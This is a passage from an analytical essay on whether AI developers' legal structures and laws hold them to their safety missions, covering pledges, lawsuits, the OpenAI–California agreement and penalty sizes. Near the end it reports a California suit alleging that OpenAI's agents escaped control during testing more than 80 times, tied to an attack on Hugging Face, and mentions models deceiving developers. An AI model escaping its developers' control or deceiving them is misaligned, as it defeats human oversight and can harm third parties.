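The voluntary commitments that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 offer only a limited third comparison. Nine of the companies had also signed the White House commitments, and the newcomers included xAI, Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu AI. All 16 promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had done so by then, but so had Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, while xAI had published only a draft. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and xAI had ever had a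 public-benefit form, so even with a complete record of who kept the Seoul promises, the comparison would depend on nearly the same few companies.

### Promises that both kinds of company loosened

The index's experts also saw some of the same retreats at companies with very different structures. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports their finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The Future of Life Institute says the same four once banned military uses of their technology and then gradually reversed those bans.

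Companies with a public mission didn't refuse military work for longer than the rest. OpenAI, then controlled by its nonprofit and with capped investor returns, dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024. Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November, and Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. That year the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

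The sharpest difference that later emerged over military work was between OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have a public-benefit structure. Gautam Mukunda (Мукунда, in *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, the Bulgarian version of his Bloomberg column) writes that OpenAI works with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones, while Anthropic refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons. He adds that Anthropic's systems were reportedly used in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

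Lobbying shows a similar split. Paul Nemitz, a critic of the technology industry, argues in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'* (2026) that OpenAI publicly calls for audits and incident reports while working against laws that would require them. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of advanced models submit safety plans and face liability for catastrophes. Meta and Google also opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic first asked for changes, then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Someone who knew only that OpenAI had a mission to benefit humanity would have had no reason to expect it to side with Meta, and might have predicted the opposite.

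### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's record shows that an ordinary company can also give up business for a principle, at least for a time. In 2018 it was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and Google said it would not renew the contract. On 7 June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles in which Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. That October, Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some of the required security clearances.

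Google published a list of AI uses it had ruled out, including weapons, in 2018 and removed it in February 2025. Two senior executives explained that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google had warned in 2018 that the list might change, so it was within its rights to remove it. But international competition in AI was already a common topic then, and a promise not to build weapons matters most when governments badly want to buy them.

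Google probably made its original promise more because of pressure from its employees than because of its legal form. The employees were hard to replace, and Google gave in within months. By 2024, C had fallen and G had risen in the rule V + C > G. That April, Google dismissed dozens of employees over protests against a contract with Israel's government, and the following year its staff had less success in defending the promise.

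At a Stanford talk, STVP's *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI* (2024), a speaker from Anthropic said that PBC status would give the company some protection from shareholder lawsuits if it held back a future model it thought unsafe. This is probably true in principle, but Google's shareholders didn't stop it from giving up military contracts in 2018. American courts rarely overrule directors who can give a plausible business reason for a decision, such as avoiding a staff revolt or a disaster. The protection would matter more if someone made a takeover offer, as in Gadinis's Twitter example, or if directors admitted they were giving up profit purely for the public's sake.

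### Meta's open models

Meta never adopted a public-benefit structure, but it made something like a public-benefit promise. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that freely available AI models would be good for the world, software developers and Meta, and he committed the company to them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By 2026 the company was not making its leading model freely available.

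Meta hasn't given up on open models entirely. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* names it among the first 25 signatories of a July 2026 letter calling for wider use of models that people can download and modify. A company can consistently believe that most models should be open and the most capable ones shouldn't, though critics might call Meta's support for the letter hypocritical. Zuckerberg had already said in 2024 that Meta would stop releasing its models if it thought that doing so had become irresponsible.

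Whether the change counts as mission drift depends on what the public was supposed to gain. Anyone can study an open model, run it privately and adapt it, and the developer can't later raise the price or withdraw it. But the developer can't recall an open model that proves dangerous either, and users can strip out its safeguards. A scorer who values openness would say that Meta broke its word for commercial reasons, while one who worries about weapons would welcome the result whatever the reasons. Meta rose two places in the AI Safety Index in the same period, though there is no sign that closing its best model was the cause.

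### How xAI stopped being a benefit corporation

Elon Musk's xAI is the only leading developer known to have given up a public-benefit form completely. Fan and Nguyen, in an article for a Harvard law journal, wrote that concerns about AI safety motivated the corporate structures of both xAI and Anthropic. JD Supra's *From Algorithms to Altruism* presented xAI as typical of a growing trend among AI start-ups.

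xAI had dropped its benefit-corporation status before November 2024. That month it joined Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its public mission, and described itself to the court as a Nevada benefit corporation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), xAI repeated this description as late as May 2025, and the change became public only after that. The description may have been a lawyer's mistake, copied from one filing to the next. Either way, xAI had freed itself from Nevada's requirement to report yearly on the public benefit it provides, and outsiders didn't notice for months.

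The institute's July 2025 list still classified xAI as a benefit corporation. Anyone who used that list to compare developers would have put xAI in the wrong group, and because that group has three companies, a third of it would have been misclassified.

Dropping its public-benefit status doesn't seem to have noticeably changed xAI's conduct. The company still ranked fourth in the index more than a year later, above Meta, and fell to seventh only in 2026. The simplest explanation is that the status never constrained xAI very much. Musk controlled the company before and after, and it had no independent trustees or nonprofit parent to object.

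### Does money always win?

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) is the most direct attempt to compare developers' structures with their conduct. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. The report compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all claim to serve humanity.

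Lévesque argues that the differences between the three developers' structures matter less than their shared need to keep raising money. She concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favor of financial interest. She expects stock market listings to make this worse.

This combines two claims that are not equally well supported. One is that a company's structure doesn't by itself make it keep to its mission, which the evidence above supports. OpenAI and Anthropic behaved differently over SB 1047 and the Pentagon's demands despite having similar structures. Google and OpenAI loosened similar promises even though their structures differ.

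Developers do not always put money first. Anthropic gave up business by refusing the Pentagon's terms and by restricting Mythos, and OpenAI paused the training of its best models in September 2026. Even Google, the only one of the three without a public-benefit structure, gave up military contracts in 2018.

Lévesque could answer that each of these decisions was good business in the long run, since Anthropic kept its staff and its reputation, OpenAI avoided another scandal, and Google calmed its engineers. She may well be right, but if every sacrifice counts as good business, nothing a developer did could disprove her conclusion. It would be easier to defend and test the narrower claim that developers give up money for the mission when the amount is small relative to their revenue or when they are ahead, and seldom otherwise. All four cases fit this claim except perhaps OpenAI's pause, which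 came when the company was behind, though the pause was short.

Lévesque's comparison could also hide a real effect of structure. Google can pay for much of its AI research from advertising profits, so Google DeepMind doesn't have to persuade new investors every year, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If structure had no effect, we might expect OpenAI and Anthropic to behave worse than Google DeepMind, because they are under more pressure to earn money. But their published scores are slightly better. That could mean that the trust and the nonprofit are doing some good, or that Google is under other pressures, such as the threat that chatbots pose to its search engine.

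Comparing OpenAI before and after its changes of legal form doesn't isolate the effect of structure either. It changed form each time because it needed more money, so it was under more commercial pressure after each change than before. If it then kept fewer promises, either the new form or the pressure that led to it could be the cause, and we can't tell which from OpenAI's history alone.

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought that one corporation shouldn't control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks in 2021, which hints that parent companies may usually refuse such structures when they have a choice. Most developers with a public-benefit structure had founders who were free to choose it, so even a clear difference in conduct could be due to selection rather than the structure itself.

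## Can anyone hold a developer to its mission?

The structure founders choose can constrain a company's later leaders only if someone has the legal right to enforce it and a reason to do so. For AI developers, the enforcer could be a state attorney general, a donor, a shareholder, a consumer regulator or, since 2026, an official enforcing one of the new laws on safety frameworks. The public, whom the missions are supposed to benefit, mostly can't sue over them.

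### Attorneys general and charity law

A charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous to go to court, so the state attorney general acts for them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", so Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, is their legal representative. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has similar powers in his state, where OpenAI's nonprofit holds assets.

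To win a charity case, an attorney general has to show that directors used the charity's assets for some other purpose or breached their duties of care and loyalty. A court can order the directors to stop, make them repay losses or remove them. A breach is hard to prove when the purpose is as broad as benefiting humanity, because courts usually defer to directors who made an informed decision and had no personal interest in it. OpenAI's leaders have large stakes in its business partners, so courts may defer to them less on some contracts.

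In September 2025, after reports of deaths linked to ChatGPT, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it, according to Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025). They had leverage because OpenAI wanted them not to oppose its restructuring. In May, OpenAI (2025) had assured Bonta that it was meeting its legal obligations and would continue to do so.

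None of this applies to Anthropic, which has never been a charity.

### What OpenAI agreed with California

On 27 October 2025 Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI accepted the conditions in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The table groups the main ones.

| What OpenAI agreed to | What is known a year later, or what the condition leaves open |
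|---|---|
| The foundation appoints and removes the company's directors, and must approve changes to its mission, a sale of the company or new voting rights | In force, but the foundation's board may choose to give up its controlling shares |
| The company has the same mission as the foundation and publishes the OpenAI charter | The charter was still online in August 2026 |
| On safety and security, directors consider only the mission | Outsiders can't see how directors reach these decisions |
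| The foundation's safety committee can halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds | The chair, Zico Kolter, has testified to two formal requests for delay |
| The committee's chair stays off the company's board but may attend its meetings | Kolter sits only on the foundation's board |
| A second director serves only on the foundation's board within a year | Kept, about six weeks before the deadline |
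| Most of the company's directors are independent | The company's own board decides who is independent |
| The foundation gets reasonable use of the company's research, products and staff without charge | The foundation decides what is reasonable if the two disagree |
| OpenAI continues to reduce risks to teenagers | No standard to meet; eight states sued in October 2026, partly over harm to children |
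| The company reports publicly every year on its progress towards the mission | No measure of progress, so almost any report would do |
| Foundation directors make themselves available to Bonta's office twice a year and company executives every quarter, and OpenAI supplies timely information | The meetings are private; Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding information about incidents |
| The foundation gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, mission or headquarters, or to a cut in its own rights, and pays for the state's review | Selling shares that can't elect directors isn't on the list |
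| Directors who sit on both boards have yearly training in their duties | The company's compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training |
| Both headquarters stay in California | Directors may move them if their legal duties require it |

The agreement is more binding than most promises developers have made. OpenAI can't rewrite it alone, because ending it requires both sides' written consent. Several conditions are also specific enough to check. Bonta reserved all his rights and made his consent depend on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him. If OpenAI misled him, he could presumably challenge the restructuring.

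But the agreement is weaker where OpenAI's commercial interests are at stake. It sets no penalty for a breach, and disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI can change its charter, including the promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, without first telling California. Delaware obtained slightly more. Jennings's conditions require the company to use the charter's principles in carrying out the mission, and OpenAI must warn her of significant changes to its governance.

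The main weakness is the overlap between the boards, which grew in July 2026 when two finance executives joined both. If the company released a model recklessly, a majority of the foundation's directors would be judging a decision they had overseen. But a fully separate board wouldn't necessarily work better. The Ben & Jerry's directors were mostly independent of Unilever but didn't control the people who ran the company.

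OpenAI's test of independence is also generous. The *OpenAI Report Card* points out that the company has counted its chair, Bret Taylor, as independent although he runs Sierra, one of its business partners. The foundation has a right to ask the company for staff and resources, but it doesn't have to pass them on to its safety committee. The report card therefore overstates another condition when it claims that the foundation has to staff and fund the committee properly.

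### Musk's lawsuit

Donors usually can't sue a charity over how it spends their money unless they attached conditions to the gift. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, arguing that he had given the money for a specific charitable purpose and that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed that purpose.

Musk wanted the court to remove both men and undo the 2025 restructuring. He also sought more than $100 billion in damages for OpenAI's nonprofit, not for himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*.

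The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had "stolen a charity", using his support for an altruistic research project to build a business that made them rich. OpenAI replied that he was trying to damage a competitor of xAI, his own company. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) recounts that Musk had also sought control of OpenAI for himself, proposing in early 2018 to take a majority stake in a for-profit arm or merge OpenAI into Tesla.

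OpenAI's history of the dispute makes it hard to believe that Musk donated on the understanding that OpenAI would never have a for-profit arm. But it doesn't show that OpenAI kept its promises to anyone else. A self-interested plaintiff can still be right about a charity, and a donor who once accepted a limited for-profit arm could reasonably object to one with uncapped returns.

On 18 May, after less than two hours, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so it didn't decide any of this. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Harm before the cut-off dates, August 2021 and August 2022 respectively, didn't count. Musk said he didn't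 understand what OpenAI was becoming until 2023, but OpenAI said that someone so close to it should have known sooner.

Musk said the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal that International Business Times reported as under way in July was xAI's, in a separate case about trade secrets. Even if Musk won an appeal on timing, the judges would probably send the case back for more proceedings without ruling on OpenAI's mission.

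Short time limits on lawsuits make it hard for donors to challenge mission drift. A donor who sued over OpenAI's capped-profit company in 2019 would have been challenging an arrangement that still looked quite restrictive. A donor who waited until OpenAI removed the cap in 2025 might be told that the suit was too late because the trouble had begun years earlier. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such cases, which makes gradual change much easier to challenge.

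Official approval also makes a private challenge harder. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that the judge was very reluctant to undo the work of the attorneys general. Bonta hadn't wanted to join forces with Musk, and in early 2025 he asked to be removed from the case, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). Still, the suit forced OpenAI to hand over documents and its leaders to testify, so the public learned about Altman's investments and the safety committee's delays.

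### Shareholders and public benefit corporation law

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against the public's interests. To show a breach, a shareholder must usually prove that the directors had a conflict of interest, didn't inform themselves, or made a decision that nobody of sound judgment would have approved. A director who releases a risky model after reading and discussing a safety report would probably not be in breach.

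Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to outsiders just because those outsiders have an interest in the public benefit. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%.

A 2% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation it reached in 2026, so few holders besides the foundation, Microsoft and SoftBank could sue alone. At Anthropic, a $2 million stake is enough, which is about 20,600 shares at the first closing price. NPR estimates that the average employee's equity is worth 20 times that, so many employees could bring a case if they own enough shares outright. But an employee who did so would be suing her own employer and might lower the value of most of what she owns.

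*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers staff and suppliers the greater threat to the mission. PBC law also does little about them, because it leaves enforcement to people who would often profit from a breach.

The reporting rules are also weak. A Delaware PBC has to tell its shareholders at least every two years how it has promoted its public benefit, but it can choose its own measures and needn't publish the result or have anyone check it. OpenAI has promised California a yearly public report, which is a stricter commitment. Since 2020, a Delaware company has needed only an ordinary majority of votes to give up PBC status, instead of two-thirds. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's founders could probably block such a change, but many other companies have no equivalent.

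No Delaware court is known to have ordered a PBC to put its public benefit ahead of profit.

### When a mission statement is a false claim

Officials can also use consumer law against a company that misled people, without having to prove that it failed its mission. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer regulator, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company didn't mean to deceive anyone.

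But the law allows puffery, meaning boasts so vague that no reasonable person would rely on them. OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity is probably puffery. A court might also treat Taylor's statement to Newsmax that "Safety is our highest priority" as a boast, or it might ask what OpenAI spent on safety. A claim that staff constantly monitor tests in a sealed environment is a statement of fact that records could prove false.

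Bonta has mostly relied on claims of the last kind. On 16 November 2026 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, although it had missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

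California's suit against OpenAI rests on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on charity law. Attorney General Rob Bonta may have found it easier to show that OpenAI described its tests incorrectly than that it had abandoned its mission to benefit humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity", but the case doesn't depend on whether that statement was sincere.

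OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI also points to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published. The first argument doesn't answer the accusation of deception, because sharing a danger with other developers doesn't excuse a company for describing its own precautions inaccurately. The reports may help OpenAI more, at least in defending what it has done since July. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

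Other states had already sued over ChatGPT itself, starting with Florida in June 2026. Florida's suit names Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. In its complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, Idaho accuses OpenAI of misleading people into seeing the company as "a responsible actor" and ChatGPT as "teen-appropriate". A parent could rely on the claim that ChatGPT is teen-appropriate, though "a responsible actor" may well be puffery.

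Arizona comes closest to suing OpenAI over its mission. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports Arizona's argument that OpenAI moved away from its public-interest purpose by letting commercial priorities overshadow safety. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it would keep improving its protections for young users.

On the same day as those eight suits, the FTC sent legal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic. The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and some marketing material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, which cites an unnamed source who spoke to Axios. The FTC confirmed the demands but hasn't said whether it has found a violation. In 2023, it made a similar demand of OpenAI, asking for all the company's advertisements and public statements about what its products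 could do, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*.

A company can be sued for false advertising over a statement that isn't an advertisement. California's highest court ruled in 2002 that Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, so the state's laws against false advertising could apply. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. A developer could face a similar claim over a blog post about its safety tests.

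Now that Anthropic is listed, its shareholders can also sue if they lose money because it misstated important facts. Courts have treated vague and specific statements differently here too. Goldman Sachs had told investors that its clients' interests always came first. In 2023 an appeals court refused to let investors sue as a group because the statement was too generic to have kept the share price up. Massey Energy had published injury rates along with its claims to put safety first. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, a judge let investors' claims proceed, and the case settled for $265 million.

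Securities law protects investors, not the public, so it can work against a mission as well as for it. Shareholders could sue Anthropic if it lied about testing a model, but also if it gave up large profits for safety without having warned them that it might. Both consumer and securities law also give developers a reason to be vague, since describing safety tests precisely creates a legal risk that stating only a broad mission does not.

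### Laws that make a framework binding

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, partly corrects this by requiring large developers to be specific. Its main duties apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train models using more than a set amount of computing. They must publish and follow a safety framework covering catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people. They may not make materially false statements about those risks or about complying with the framework. They must report the most serious incidents to the state within 15 days. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

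SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break its own framework, which was previously only an embarrassment, but each company still decides most of what its framework contains. It can loosen the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had described that policy as voluntary and published a separate framework for complying with SB 53, so the pledge may never have been legally binding.

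Vague wording can weaken the duty further. In its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project alleged a breach of SB 53, and OpenAI relied on the framework's ambiguous wording in its defence. It is also unclear whether SB 53 would require a developer to report something like the Hugging Face attack. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, though a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers.

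OpenAI has since asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to add shutdown controls and independent audits to the law, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Newsom signed two more bills on AI safeguards in 2026.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, leaves developers to write their own frameworks, as SB 53 does. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever their frameworks contained, with penalties of up to $30 million. The final law contains no such ban.

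The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. Developers can't change this requirement the way they can change their own policies.

American state laws on AI safety may not last. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* notes that President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but federal lawsuits or a new act of Congress could override it.

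### Which routes cost enough to matter?

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue works out at about $75,000 a minute. The table compares possible penalties with that figure.

| Penalty | Amount | Time OpenAI needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's suit, if each of 80 incidents is one violation by each of two defendants | $400,000 | 5 minutes |
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| A repeated violation of the RAISE Act | $3 million | 40 minutes |
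| What Johnson & Johnson had to pay California for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh | $302 million | 3 days |
| The European Union's maximum fine | 3% of a year's revenue | 11 days |
| What Facebook paid the FTC in 2019 for breaking an earlier order on privacy | $5 billion | 46 days |

The first row uses the penalty of $2,500 per violation reported in International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The total depends heavily on what a judge counts as a violation. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the courts counted hundreds of thousands of misleading communications. If the judge counted each Californian who saw a false safety claim, OpenAI could owe billions.

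In the rule V + C > G + W, the fines under SB 53 and the RAISE Act add almost nothing to C, the cost of breaking a promise. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter a developer that expected to gain $1 billion by releasing a model early. These laws may still matter indirectly, because a proven violation would give customers, investors and other regulators a reason to act. The FTC's demands matter more for a similar reason. A first case often ends in an order without a large fine, but breaking that order can lead to one, as it did with Facebook's $5 billion penalty.

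Court orders threaten developers more than fines do. Arkansas is asking a judge to restrict OpenAI's advanced testing and work on self-improving models until it adds safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. California also wants court-ordered changes, as well as any profits from the risky practices. If a judge stopped OpenAI's largest training run for three months, OpenAI might lose ground to Anthropic, which is the kind of loss developers seem to fear most. Judges will probably hesitate to order such a halt while the federal government is urging developers to go faster.

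Charity law could have even more serious consequences for OpenAI, because an attorney general can ask a court to remove directors or recover assets. In 2025 Bonta and Jennings kept the nonprofit in control without winning a case, because OpenAI needed their approval to keep its investors' money. They have less leverage now that OpenAI has restructured, though the company will want to avoid controversy in the year before its planned listing in 2027. For Anthropic, the nearest equivalents are a shareholder lawsuit and an order from a consumer regulator, and neither can require the company to serve humanity.

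The law gives outsiders some reason to trust what OpenAI and Anthropic say about their current tests and safeguards, because a false statement could lead to an investigation or a court order. It gives them much less reason to expect either company to keep promises it is free to change.

Enforcement also depends on officials who face economic pressure. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies brought California $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025), Bonta announced the agreement with OpenAI and listed the company's promise to stay in California among his achievements, alongside its promises on safety. He still sued the company a year later, but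 slowing a developer's growth could hurt the finances of a state that relies on it.
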